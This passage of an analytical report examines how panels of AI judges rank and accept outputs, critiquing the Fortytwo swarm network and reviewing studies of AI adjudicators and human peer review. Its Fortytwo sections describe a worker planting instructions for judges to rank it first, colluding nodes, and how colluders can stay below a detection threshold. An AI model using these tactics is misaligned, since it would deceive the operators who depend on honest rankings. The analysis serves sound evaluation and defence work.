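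Twenty labels were enough because her agents' accuracies on MMLU varied so widely, from 43% to 83%. Kohli's nine judges ranged only from 64% to 72% on his version of MNLI. An accuracy measured on twenty items has a standard error of about ten points, so which of his judges scored highest would be mostly luck. Telling a judge who is right 72% of the time from one who is right 68% of the time would take roughly 640 items for the difference to be twice its standard error. An operator who relies on the top scorer alone also loses the panel's protection against a judge with a stake in the result.

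## From first place to an accepted result

A counting rule puts some output first even when all of them are wrong, so the operator has to decide separately whether to accept the winner. Judges can help if the operator requires a minimum level of agreement or asks them directly whether the winner is good enough. Their approval isn't enough to call the winner verified, because judges who share a mistake can pass a bad output at every stage.

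### Agreement that random ballots would not produce

An operator can require the judges to agree more than judges who rank at random would. Suppose five judges each pick one of the six possible orders of three outputs at random. Each of the other four judges matches the first judge's order with probability 1/6, so all five ballots are identical with probability $(1/6)^4 = 1/1296$.

When agreement is weaker, a program can list all 7,776 possible sets of five ballots and calculate Kendall's W for each. The last column of the table gives the share of these sets with a W at least as high as the panel's.

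| Five ballots | Kendall's W | Share of random panels that agree at least as much |
|---|---|---|
| Five A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.08% |
| Three A, B, C; one B, A, C; one A, C, B | 0.64 | 3.9% |
| Three A, B, C; two B, C, A | 0.28 | 37% |

At the usual 5% threshold, the first two panels pass and the third, the five-ballot example from earlier sections, fails. Mean tau gives a different figure for the same five ballots, with 20% of random panels scoring at least as high as the example's 0.2. The operator should therefore choose both the measure and the threshold before the vote.

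For larger panels, an approximation replaces the full list. If $m$ judges rank $n$ outputs at random, $m(n-1)W$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. With six outputs, six judges need a W of about 0.37 to pass at the 5% level, but fifty judges need only 0.04, so a large panel can pass with hardly any agreement.

Passing the test shows that something about the outputs influenced several judges in the same way. The judges may have responded to quality, but they may also have responded to length or shared a false belief. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, for example, 9.1% of their verdicts were wrong. Ding (2026) similarly reports in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that confident errors recurred across models from different providers more often than a chance baseline predicted.

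### Comparing the winner with a known answer

The operator can also add a reference output, an answer known to be barely acceptable, without telling the judges which one it is. The operator then accepts the winner only if a majority of judges rank it above the reference. If every candidate is bad, the reference should beat them all.

This has to be a direct vote between the two, because Borda points depend on the other outputs. In the five-ballot example, if A is the reference and B and C are the candidates, B beats A by 7 points to 6, although three of the five judges think B is worse than an acceptable answer. In a direct vote, B loses to A 3–2 with or without C. Comparing points would also let a maker use duplicates to get a bad output accepted.

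A narrow majority is weak evidence that the winner is better than the reference. If the two are equally good and five judges choose between them at random, at least three prefer the winner half the time, and all five do so 3% of the time. With 25 judges, 18 or more prefer the winner about 2% of the time. These figures assume that the judges are independent and that the operator didn't use the same ballots to choose the winner. Reusing those ballots favors the winner, because the luckiest of several equally good outputs tends to finish first. A second panel that compares only the winner and the reference avoids this bias, though it can still repeat the first panel's mistakes.

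AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks Hu and colleagues used, measures only how often a model beats its reference answer, so it doesn't test how well a reference works as a pass mark. Using a reference as a pass mark suits work that varies in quality, such as essays or summaries, where an operator may have earlier answers that people found barely good enough. It is of little use for a new question with a single right answer, because an operator who had a correct reference wouldn't need the workers.

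### Keeping only the order that enough judges share

A panel may agree about some outputs and not others. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2025) uses an algorithm that keeps only the part of the ranking that enough judges support. Yu, Zeng and colleagues needed reliable rankings to test reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Four judges, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored and ranked responses from ten models according to a stated principle, such as a preference for concise language.

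The algorithm starts with one judge's ranking and looks for the longest list of outputs, in that judge's order, in which at least $K$ judges support the order of every pair. It repeats this for each judge and keeps the longest list it finds. Yu and colleagues give three out of four judges as an example of $K$. The list can't contain a cycle because it always follows one judge's ranking.

On the five-ballot example with $K = 4$, B above C is the only preference with enough support, and all five judges share it. The algorithm therefore returns B, C and drops A. Three of the five judges prefer A to B, so the first output on a partial list is not necessarily the panel's favourite. An operator who wants a winner should also require that at least $K$ judges prefer the first output to each of the others, including the dropped ones. No output in the example meets that condition, so the operator would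 accept none.

Two people then checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both considered valid. The two gave the same verdict 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57. The final set has 1,002 rankings, averaging about 32 pairs each. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so this average would fit an algorithm that usually drops one or two responses. Because people removed the rankings they found faulty, the quality of the final set doesn't show how reliable the algorithm is by itself.

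### Separate votes to accept or reject

A ranking ballot has no "none of these" option, so the operator can ask each judge separately whether the winner is correct. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested committees that accept an answer only if every member calls it correct. The answers were SQL database queries written for 82 tasks about an online shop. The researchers ran each query on ten databases with different contents and counted it as correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query on all ten.

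The researchers first had fifteen open models attempt the tasks. The best six then judged 492 queries, their own and one another's, in every possible committee of one to six members. The paper gives most of the rates in charts, so the table is approximate.

| Committee size | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 60% for some judges, fewer for stricter ones | Almost none for the most lenient judges, many more for stricter ones |
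| 2 or 3 | Under about 60% for the best committees | Very few for the best committees |
| 4 to 6 | Few, with little difference between committees | More than for the best small committees |

Under this rule, adding a judge to a committee can only reduce the number of queries it accepts, correct or wrong. Ullah and Serwadda therefore rate each committee by the share of correct queries it accepts minus the share of wrong ones. The best single judges scored just under 0.4, and the best pairs and triples scored only slightly higher. Suppose two judges each accept 98% of correct queries and 60% of wrong ones. If they erred independently, they would both accept 96% of the correct queries and 36% of the wrong ones, a score of 0.6. The much smaller gain in the experiment suggests that the judges accepted many of the same wrong queries.

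The choice of judges also mattered. Committees with the two GPT models were often among the best, while CodeLlama, one of the weaker models, scored about zero when it judged its own queries. But five of the six models solved almost every task, so the researchers had few wrong queries for measuring false accepts. Small differences between committees may therefore be due to chance.

How far to trust an accepted answer also depends on how often the workers are right. Suppose a committee accepts 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the workers are right 90% of the time, about 94% of the accepted answers are correct, but if they are right half the time, only 66% are. An operator who tests a committee on easy tasks can therefore expect a smaller share of accepted answers to be correct on hard ones.

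### Voting before or after discussion

Prediction markets need a similar yes-or-no decision, because traders bet on future events and someone must later rule on whether each event happened. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave this job to GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. The test used 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi and treated Kalshi's rulings as the correct answers. All three models received the same search results for each question.

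When the models voted separately and Kota weighted their votes by stated confidence, the panel answered 83.4% of the questions correctly. The best individual model scored 82.4%, about 12 fewer correct answers. When the models could read one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any individual model's. Kota attributes this to confident but wrong models persuading models that had been right. Agreement reached through discussion is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement between separate votes.

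The errors of any two models correlated at between 0.53 and 0.69. By the formula in the previous section, the three models were equivalent to only 1.3 to 1.5 independent judges. The shared search results may be one reason, since a misleading article would reach all three.

Unanimity was still useful for deciding which answers to accept. Kota proposes accepting an answer only when all three models agree with high confidence, and sending the other questions to a person. On this data, the rule accepts answers to 47% of the questions, and 97.9% of those answers are correct. The weighted vote must have been right on only about 71% of the remaining questions. Kota derived the rule from these same questions, so it may do worse on new ones. Accuracy also varied by subject, and was above 92% on sports but below 67% on cryptocurrency.

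### How much disagreement to expect

Requiring unanimity can reject many correct answers, because even good judges often disagree. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often independent judges disagree on a yes-or-no question if each has the same probability of being right. They call a panel visibly split if at least two judges are on each side. With twenty judges who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel is visibly split about 61% of the time.

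As the panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become almost certain. Which of them gets there faster depends on $p$. With $m$ judges, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like $\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^m$, and the chance of at most one dissenter shrinks roughly like $p^m$. The two rates are equal when

$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)} = p, \quad\text{so}\quad 4(1-p) = p \quad\text{and}\quad p = 0.8.$$

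If judges are right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is more likely than a visible split at every panel size. Below 80%, the split eventually becomes more likely, starting at six judges for 60% accuracy and fourteen for 70%. These crossover points are not a reason to stop adding judges, since the majority keeps getting more reliable beyond them.

The margin of a vote is more informative than whether the judges split. Opposing votes from equally accurate judges cancel out, so if both answers seemed equally likely before the vote, only the difference between the two sides matters. When each judge is 70% accurate, an 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time, the same as two judges who agree. A 3–2 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge, while a 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time and a 5–0 majority 99%.

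An operator can use these figures to set a threshold. Five judges who are each right 70% of the time split 3–2 on 44% of questions. Accepting only votes of 4–1 or 5–0 leaves those questions for a person and raises the accuracy of the accepted answers from 84% to about 94%.

If a panel splits less often than independent judges would, even after allowing for easy questions and differences in skill, its members probably share errors. But you can't tell from the number of splits whether the majority is right, because judges who are right 30% of the time split as often as judges who are right 70% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues did not test any of this on real panels.

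People who see a split may not know what to do with it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI system that used both a picture of a vehicle and a list of its specifications. Seeing that the two parts of the system agreed made participants more likely to follow the advice, but seeing them disagree didn't change participants' decisions, even though it could have helped them spot errors. This may be because the display didn't explain what the disagreement meant.

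### AI adjudicators who read AI reviews

An operator might instead ask another AI system to read the judges' reasons and make the final decision. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes research by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Eight models from different families reviewed the papers, and nine AI adjudicators used reviews to decide whether to accept or reject papers. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected. When they read the human reviews of that paper instead, most recommended rejecting it.

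All nine adjudicators contradicted the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. Missing objections may explain part of the difference. Even together, the eight AI reviews left out 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised, and an adjudicator who relies on the reviews can't weigh an objection that none of them contains. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

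Conferences also make mistakes, so these figures don't show that the adjudicators were wrong. The human reviews had influenced the conferences' decisions, so adjudicators who read those reviews had an advantage in matching the decisions. The percentages are shares of all submissions, so they don't show how often a unanimous verdict contradicted the conference.

Any system that accepts or rejects work should at least be more accurate than a rule that ignores the content. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compares AI review methods with a conference's recorded decisions. The conference had rejected most of the papers, so a rule of rejecting every paper was already fairly accurate. Only one of the AI methods was more accurate than that rule, by 0.3 percentage points.

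Adjudicators may also follow the majority of reviews without weighing what each one says. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI chairs 118 conference papers, each with three vague reviews opposing the conference's real decision and one specific review supporting it. Although the chairs could read the full paper, they followed the vague majority in 48% of cases on average across eight models, including 20% with Claude Opus 5 and 71% with GLM-5.3. Chairs sometimes disagreed with the conference even when they saw only the paper, but the vague majority raised that disagreement by 17 percentage points on average.

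Telling the chairs to decide independently reduced the average from 48% to 28%. It also reduced how often they followed a majority whose reviews were specific and matched the real decision, from 99% to 91%. A second AI chair, which received the same documents and the first chair's recommendation, added little protection. It agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases.

The models did much better when they could check a claim against a record. In another part of the experiment, they acted as judges in court cases where one lawyer's argument contained a false statement about the case's history. The correct history was in the file, and only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the false statement as fact.

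### Checks from outside the panel

An operator can reasonably call a winner verified once it passes a check that doesn't depend on the judges' opinions. For code, the operator can run tests, as Ullah and Serwadda did with their ten databases. Tests can still miss errors. If a wrong query gives the right result on 80% of databases, it passes ten independent tests about 11% of the time.

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step follows from the last. A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question, because a valid proof of the wrong statement also passes.

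Similar checks may work for parts of a written answer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured how well AI systems find errors that researchers had planted in scientific papers, and how often they raise false alarms about clean copies. When a reviewer claimed that a clean paper contained a numerical error, one model call turned the claim into a calculation, a second confirmed that the numbers appeared in the paper, and a program ran the calculation. This removed the model's judgement from the arithmetic but not from the choice of what to calculate.

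A panel of three models decided whether each review had found the planted errors. If the panel split 2–1 or had low confidence, one of the three looked at the case again with the full paper. A mistake that all three models make confidently is therefore never reviewed again.

Human reviewers should therefore check a random sample of accepted winners, including unanimous ones. If they find no errors in a sample of 59, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, provided the reviewers can recognise errors. A smaller sample can reveal a serious problem. If 9.1% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, as in Kohli's test, a random sample of 30 has a 94% chance of containing at least one error. Reviewing some rejected winners also shows how many good answers the threshold rejects.

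## Fortytwo, a network whose nodes both answer and judge

In most of the experiments so far, one research team ran every model. Fortytwo is a company whose network connects models that belong to separate operators, so its counting rule has to work even though operators may want their own output to win. Larin, Naumenko and three colleagues, who all work for the company, describe the protocol and report tests of it in *Fortytwo* (2025).

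### From a question to a winner

Each machine in the network, called a node, runs a model and serves as both worker and judge. The network sends a question to nodes whose past work or declared speciality matches it, and each node answers on its own. Each node then draws up to $3N$ random pairs from the $N$ answers to compare.

The draw depends on a seed computed from the node's identity and the current state of a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Nobody can predict the seed before that state is final, so a judge can't choose which pairs it compares. Afterwards, anyone can recompute which pairs a node had to judge. The protocol also rejects any comparison that involves the judge's own output, and a node that submits one loses reputation.

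For every pair, the judge writes a short reason of 50 to 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the average in the tests was 127. The protocol then fits a Bradley-Terry model in which judges have unequal weights. If $\pi_i$ is the quality of output $i$ and $R_a$ the reputation of node $a$, the fit maximises

$$\sum_a R_a \sum_{(i,j)} \log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j},$$

where the inner sum covers every pair in which node $a$ preferred $i$ to $j$. A node with twice the reputation counts as two judges. The output with the highest quality wins.

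Because pairs are drawn at random, some may never be compared. With $M$ judges and $N$ outputs, the chance that no judge compares a particular pair is about $e^{-6M/(N-1)}$, which Larin and colleagues call negligible when $M$ is close to $N$. For 35 nodes and 35 outputs, the chance is 0.2%, but there are 595 pairs, so about 1.2 go uncompared on average. This does little harm because the nodes make 3,675 comparisons in total, and each output appears in about 210 of them.

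The published cost suggests that far fewer pairs are compared. Larin and colleagues report that judging costs 5.05 times as much as one answer from a single model, and assume that each comparison costs 5% as much as an answer. That allows only about 101 comparisons, which would leave at least 494 of the 595 pairs uncompared. At the same 5%, the full 3,675 comparisons would cost about as much as 184 answers. They mention a more efficient way of sampling pairs but don't describe it in the paper. The paper doesn't make clear whether the accuracy results used the full scheme or the more efficient one.

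The published total, including the 35 answers, is 40.05 single-model runs. The 5% covers only what the judges write, not the two outputs they also have to read. Judging adds at least two to five seconds to the time it takes to answer a simple question.

### Reputation from agreement and wins

A node's reputation combines a score for judging with a score for answering:

$$R = \alpha R^{\text{judge}} + (1-\alpha)R^{\text{answer}}.$$

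After each round $t$, the two scores move towards the node's latest results:

$$R^{\text{judge}}_{t+1} = \beta R^{\text{judge}}_t + (1-\beta)s_t, \qquad R^{\text{answer}}_{t+1} = \beta R^{\text{answer}}_t + (1-\beta)w_t.$$

Here $s_t$ is the share of the node's comparisons that match the final ranking, and $w_t$ is 1 if the node's output won and 0 otherwise. A $\beta$ close to 1 makes reputation change slowly. The paper gives no values for $\alpha$ or $\beta$. It also describes a second rule, which raises or lowers reputation by fixed steps, caps it, and reduces it when a node is inactive. The paper doesn't explain how the two rules relate.

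Under the first rule, agreeing with the final ranking probably matters far more than winning rounds. Among 35 equally good nodes, each wins about 3% of rounds, so its answering score settles near 0.03. A judge that matches the final ranking on 80% of pairs has a judging score of 0.8, while one that guesses scores 0.5 and so keeps almost two thirds of the good judge's influence. The log-odds weights from the section on the true order would give the guessing judge no influence.

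The more serious problem is that the judges' weights depend on a ranking that those weights helped produce. As with Dawid-Skene, a bloc of similar judges can gain weight because its members agree with one another. If three copies of a model that is right 60% of the time outvote two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, the copies' judging scores rise to 1 and the better judges' scores fall to 0.56. It would then take six of the better judges to outvote the copies, up from four at the start.

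Testing nodes on questions with known answers can break this circle. Larin and colleagues mention comparing nodes' rankings with "held-out ground truth", and a node whose reputation drops too far must again pass tests with known answers. They don't report how often the network checks working judges against known answers. If such checks are rare, a high reputation mostly shows that a node agrees with the others.

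### The company's results

Larin and colleagues tested a network of 35 nodes running three open models: 12 copies of GLM 4.5, 17 of GPT-OSS 120B and 7 of Qwen3 235B. These counts add up to 36, not the stated 35. The copies ran at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Most results are averages of five runs with different random seeds.

The table compares the network with the best single model in each row of Fortytwo's own guide for AI agents. The last column gives the difference as a number of questions.

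| Benchmark | Questions | Fortytwo | Best single model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 85.9% | Grok 4, 87.7% | About 4 fewer right |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 315 | 84.4% | Grok 4, 81.9% | About 8 more |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 500 | 99.6% | An OpenAI model, 99.4% | 1 more |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 30 | 96.6% | GPT-5, 94.3% | Less than 1 more |

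The network leads by more than about one question only on LiveCodeBench. The same guide nevertheless claims that the network "consistently outperforms any single model", and Fortytwo's (2025) announcement lists GPQA Diamond among the tests on which the network beat Grok 4. The single models also had only one attempt per question, while the network chose among about 35 outputs. A fairer test would let a single model make 35 attempts and then rank them itself.

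The main evidence for ranking is a comparison with majority voting by the same models on GPQA Diamond. The network scored 85.90%, compared with 68.69% for the majority vote. This gap of about 34 questions is far too large to be due to chance.

Ranking can beat voting because a minority answer can win on its merits. In one riddle, a waterproof glove falls from a car crossing a bridge over a river. The most common answer was that the glove would be 5 kilometres downstream an hour later, but the judges preferred an answer that it would be lying on the bridge. Larin and colleagues selected this example, so it only illustrates the mechanism.

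But the size of the gap depends on the baseline, and majority voting's 68.69% is surprisingly low. The lowest score among the five single models in the paper's comparison was 81%, shared by two models. One of them was DeepSeek R1, which operators can run on the network. The text and tables don't give separate scores for GLM, GPT-OSS and Qwen. If each scored around 80% alone, majority voting did worse than any of them, and the network's gain over a single member was about 6 points instead of 17.

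The mix of models may have weakened the vote. Nearly half the nodes ran GPT-OSS, and copies of a model at temperature zero give almost the same answer every time. If all 17 copies made the same mistake and the other two models each chose a different option, the mistake would win with 17 votes to 12 and 7. A bug in how the program read the answer letters could also have lowered the score. Publishing the individual votes would show whether either of these happened.

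### What each part of the protocol adds

Larin and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and measured accuracy on GPQA Diamond.

| Version | Accuracy | Change as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.9% | – |
| Judges weighted equally | 83.2% | −1.7 |
| One model does all the ranking | 82.4% | −2.5 |
| No written reasons | 79.6% | −5.3 |
| One temperature for all nodes | 75.8% | −10.1 |

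The table lists the full system at 84.9%, one point below the headline result of 85.9%. The first three changes are consistent with that lower starting score, but the last is consistent with 85.9%, so the table seems to mix two sets of runs. Each question is worth half a point, so the benefit of reputation weights is about three questions. The table gives no margins of error.

In the third row, one model did all the ranking, and the system still scored 13.7 points above the majority vote. On these figures, most of the gain came from comparing the outputs at all, and little came from having several kinds of judge. Varying the temperature mattered most, probably because it gave the judges a wider choice of outputs.

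Written reasons added 5.3 points, whereas in Kohli's experiment, asking judges to reason step by step lowered the panel's accuracy. Kohli's judges mostly labeled short sentences, while Fortytwo's judges compared long scientific answers, in which a written check can expose a wrong step.

Accuracy rose quickly between three and seven nodes and levelled off at around thirty. Correlated errors would produce a plateau like this, because further copies of the same three models add few new judgements. But each new node also adds a candidate answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more judges from that of more candidates. Larin and colleagues leave open whether a more varied network would keep improving.

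### Irrelevant text and the "prompt injection" claim

The paper's abstract reports that "prompt injection" lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.12 points, compared with 6.20 for a single-model baseline. The test was milder than prompt injection in the usual sense, which means hiding instructions in a text so that a model follows them instead of its user. In the published example, the researchers added a remark about a hungry cat on a roof to a chemistry question and relabelled the options Z, X, C and V.

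| Model | Points lost | Accuracy with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|
| Fortytwo | 0.12 | 85.78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.20 | 83.20% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.20 | 83.80% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.55 | 74.45% |
| Grok 4 | 8.20 | 79.50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10.80 | 70.20% |

Each loss here is a model's score without the added text minus its score with it. The paper reports a loss of 11.20 for DeepSeek R1. It also reports that the five single models average 77.62% with the added text, but their individual scores average 78.23%, so the mean loss is 5.59 points, not 6.20.

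Larin and colleagues divide 6.20 by 0.12 and call the network 52 times as robust. A loss of 0.12 points is a quarter of one question, so one more wrong answer per run would reduce that ratio to about ten. The two best single models lost only about two questions each. The "baseline" consists of five models that were not in the network, so to show that ranking filters out distractions, the researchers would need to test GLM, GPT-OSS and Qwen alone on the same altered questions.

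The test didn't cover a more direct form of prompt injection that such a network faces. A dishonest worker could put instructions to the judges in its output, such as a request to rank it first. Larin and colleagues argue that this text would have to sway most of the judges. But nearly half of these nodes ran the same model, so the same text could sway many of them at once.

### Dishonest nodes and the one-third limit

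Computer scientists call a node Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different nodes. The name comes from a puzzle that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982, in which generals have to agree on a plan although some are traitors. With three generals and one traitor, agreement can fail. Suppose the first general orders the second to attack, but the third tells the second that the first ordered a retreat. The second can't tell whether the first gave conflicting orders or the third is lying.

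In general, agreement with $f$ traitors requires at least $3f+1$ participants, so a network of 35 nodes can tolerate 11. This limit concerns whether the honest nodes end up with the same record, not whether that record is true.

Larin and colleagues replaced some of the nodes with ones that gave random or deliberately harmful rankings. They report accuracy above 70% with up to 30% of the nodes dishonest, and write that reputation weights let the network exceed the one-third limit. But 30% is within that limit. The limit was also derived for a problem other than ranking outputs, so a ranking network that tolerated more dishonest nodes wouldn't contradict it.

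Dishonest judges do more damage if they work against the others than if they vote at random. Suppose honest judges order 70% of pairs correctly. If 30% of the panel votes at random, average accuracy falls to 64%, and a large panel of independent judges would still find the better output. If that 30% always picks the worse output, the average falls to 49%, and adding more judges in the same proportions makes the result worse. The paper's written summary doesn't report the two cases separately, so the 70% figure is weak evidence about an organised attack.

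### Colluders and false identities

The bar on judging one's own output doesn't make the rule impartial, because a node can still push its rivals down. It also doesn't stop two nodes from helping each other. To detect such pairs, the protocol records $c_{ij}$, the share of rounds in which node $i$ ranked node $j$ in the top half. With 35 random rankings, this share would average 0.51. Once it passes a threshold, typically 1.2 times the expected value or about 0.62, the protocol multiplies the weight for that pair by

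$$e^{-\lambda(c_{ij}-0.62)}, \qquad \lambda \text{ between } 10 \text{ and } 20.$$

An honest judge can trigger this penalty. If node $j$ usually gives good answers and the judge ranks it in the top half 90% of the time, the weight falls to about 6% even at the lower value of $\lambda$. Two colluders can avoid the penalty by favouring each other in 60% of rounds and saving their support for the questions that matter. Comparing $c_{ij}$ with how highly the other judges rank node $j$ would penalise more colluders and fewer honest judges.

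Larin and colleagues report simulations in which running more than one identity is never profitable when $\lambda$ is above 10. Their formula for an attacker's income leaves out the threshold, so it penalises all support, not just support above the threshold. Under this formula, two identities that ranked each other at random would each keep only 0.6% of their normal income. The result also assumes that entry costs far more than taking part, so it doesn't show that attacks would be unprofitable under the protocol with its threshold.

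To join, a new node has to answer test questions, with harder questions counting for more. The company calls this proof of capability. An attacker has to do as much work for each account as an honest newcomer does, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of accounts, but the attacker can then use those accounts in many rounds.

The company's guide sets the pass mark for the entry test at 17 out of 20. The reactivation test consists of choices between two options. If the entry test does too, a node that guesses passes about once in 776 attempts, but a node that is right 70% of the time passes about once in nine. The guide tells agents to try up to three times if they fail. Passing is also weak evidence about a node's later work, because Fortytwo, in its documentation, recommends an extremely powerful model for the test and lets operators switch to any other model afterwards.

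Another defence reduces the influence of rounds with an unusual number of participants. If twice as many nodes as normal take part, the round has between a quarter and half its usual weight in the reputation calculation. This makes it harder to build reputation by flooding a round with false accounts. It doesn't change the winner of that round, so the person who asked the question still receives the attacker's answer.

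### Checking the computation or scoring the output

Instead of ranking answers, some other networks for AI services use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model. Larin and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10,000 times as much computation as running the model. Others use less computation by accepting each result unless someone challenges it, typically within seven days. Both methods can reveal that a provider secretly used a weaker model, but neither checks whether the promised model answered correctly.

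A third design, Proof of Quality, has a small model score each output. According to Larin and colleagues, scoring takes less than 1% of the compute needed to produce the output, but such scorers agree with people less than 70% of the time on complex work. Fortytwo's comparisons use far more compute, and the Fortytwo paper doesn't test them against a scorer on the same outputs.

### The network in 2026

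By April 2026, changes to Fortytwo's procedure had removed two of the problems above. A node that answers a question can no longer judge the outputs for that question, so it can't help its own output by ranking rival outputs lower. Judges rank all the outputs they receive instead of drawing random pairs. They separately mark which outputs are good enough, and the person who asked can see what share of judges approved the winner.

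The circularity now affects what judges earn. Judges stake network points, about 18 for the simplest questions. Those whose rankings are close to the final one get their points back and share what the others lose. Only outputs that enough judges marked as good count towards closeness, so judges lose nothing by disagreeing about the rest. But a judge who notices an error that most of the panel missed can lose its stake for ranking that output low.

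A bonus adds to the pressure to conform. Established judges with a running accuracy of at least 99% earn 250 points for each question they judge well. If accuracy means the share of ballots close to the consensus, a judge needs 99 matches to offset each mismatch. The guide tells agents to rank honestly, but these rewards go to judges who correctly predict the majority, as the section on incentives explained.

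The size of the network is hard to establish. In March 2026, the company's homepage, *AI research lab building Swarm Inference*, listed 1,048 active nodes and agents in one place and 210 active nodes in another, with about 5,800 completed answers a day. The two counts may cover different things, and neither shows how many separate people control the nodes. In May, Fortytwo's documentation still described a development network that used a test blockchain, ran small models on home computers, and required operators to apply for a place. The published results may not carry over to that network, because they came from larger models that need high-end hardware. The documentation lists three papers, all by the company.

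The company also sells Prime, which Fortytwo's *Prime* describes as a "curated swarm of frontier models", for $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. According to Fortytwo's *Prime Skill*, the models still select the answer by ranking one another. Curation makes false identities much less of a threat because strangers can't add their own accounts, but customers have to trust the company to choose models that don't make the same mistakes.

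## Competitions in which human applicants rank one another

The longest record of workers judging their competitors comes from people. Astronomers compete for telescope time by writing proposals, and several observatories now ask applicants to judge one another's proposals. The applicants are both workers and judges, and their proposals are the outputs.

Michael Merrifield, an astronomer, and Donald Saari, an expert on the mathematics of voting, proposed the method in *Telescope time without tears* (2009). Merrifield had received 113 applications to assess for the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which would have taken a working week even at 20 minutes each.

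### A bonus for matching the consensus

Under their scheme, each applicant receives a small number $m$ of rival proposals from the same field and ranks them. Applicants who miss the deadline forfeit their own proposals. A Borda count then combines these short ballots. If $m$ applicants rank a proposal, it can earn at most $m(m-1)$ points, and dividing its total by that maximum gives a score between 0 and 1.

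The organiser then compares each ballot with the order of the same proposals in the combined ranking. Let $D$ be the total number of places by which the two orders differ, and $D_{\max}$ the total for an exactly reversed ballot. The applicant's agreement score is

$$Q = 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\max}}.$$

Applicants with a high $Q$ move up a few places in the final list, and those with a low $Q$ move down. Merrifield and Saari tell applicants to rank proposals in the order they expect the community to choose, even if they disagree with that order. The ballots are therefore forecasts of the consensus, and the bonus creates the pressure to conform described in the section on incentives.

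The US National Science Foundation (NSF) piloted the scheme in 2013, with seven proposals per applicant. In an example from NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals*, the consensus is A, B, C, D, E, F, G and one applicant submits D, A, E, G, F, B, C. A is one place out, B and C are each four places out, and the total across all seven proposals is 18. A reversed ballot would total 24, so $Q = 1 - 18/24 = 0.25$.

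NSF's bonus is $2aQ$, where $a$ is roughly the average gap between the scores of neighbouring proposals. Suppose a group has 30 proposals with scores from 0.05 to 0.95, so $a = 0.90/30 = 0.03$. The applicant in the example gets a bonus of 0.015, which raises their own proposal to 0.515 if it scored 0.50. A rival whose proposal scored 0.48, but whose ballot was only 4 places from the consensus, gets a bonus of 0.05 and overtakes the applicant with 0.53.

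NSF describes the largest bonus as a move of two positions, but scores usually bunch together in the middle of a list, where a bonus of $2a$ could move a proposal past more than two others. The reward for careful work is also smaller than it looks, because a random ranking of seven proposals earns a third of the full bonus on average. Such a ranking differs from the consensus by an average of 16 places in total, which is closer than the ballot in NSF's example.

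### What happened at NSF, ESO and ALMA

NSF planned to divide the proposals into groups of 25 to 40, without a review panel, and leave the final decisions to a programme director. According to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020), the pilot received 131 applications and NSF published no report on it. The lack of a report is unfortunate because the pilot is the only use described here that is known to have rewarded agreement.

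In 2014, the Gemini Observatory compared applicants' rankings with its committee's grades. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports some correlation, but the proposals the committee rated highest weren't in the trial. One applicant declined to take part because they expected to get telescope time anyway.

Kerzendorf and colleagues describe a larger trial that ESO ran in 2018. It had no effect on who got telescope time. Volunteers submitted 172 proposals, and each volunteer graded eight proposals from 1 to 5 instead of ranking them. ESO's usual committee assessed the same proposals, so the two sets of assessments can be compared.

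Kerzendorf and colleagues conclude that the method is statistically the same as a traditional panel. Applicants did disagree among themselves about as much as committee members do. Two random groups of three applicants shared 41% of their top quarter, compared with 45% for similar groups of committee members in earlier data. But the applicants and the committee often chose different proposals. Before the committee met, only 16 of the applicants' top 43 proposals were also in the committee's top 43. Chance alone would give about 11, and the researchers' simulation predicted about 22, with a wide margin of error.

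After the meeting, the overlap was 9 out of 34, almost exactly what chance would give. The committee had already discarded its lowest-rated proposals, and the rest may have been harder to tell apart. Among the trial proposals still in contention, only 56% of the committee's own earlier top quarter stayed there after the meeting. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the applicants or the committee chose better.

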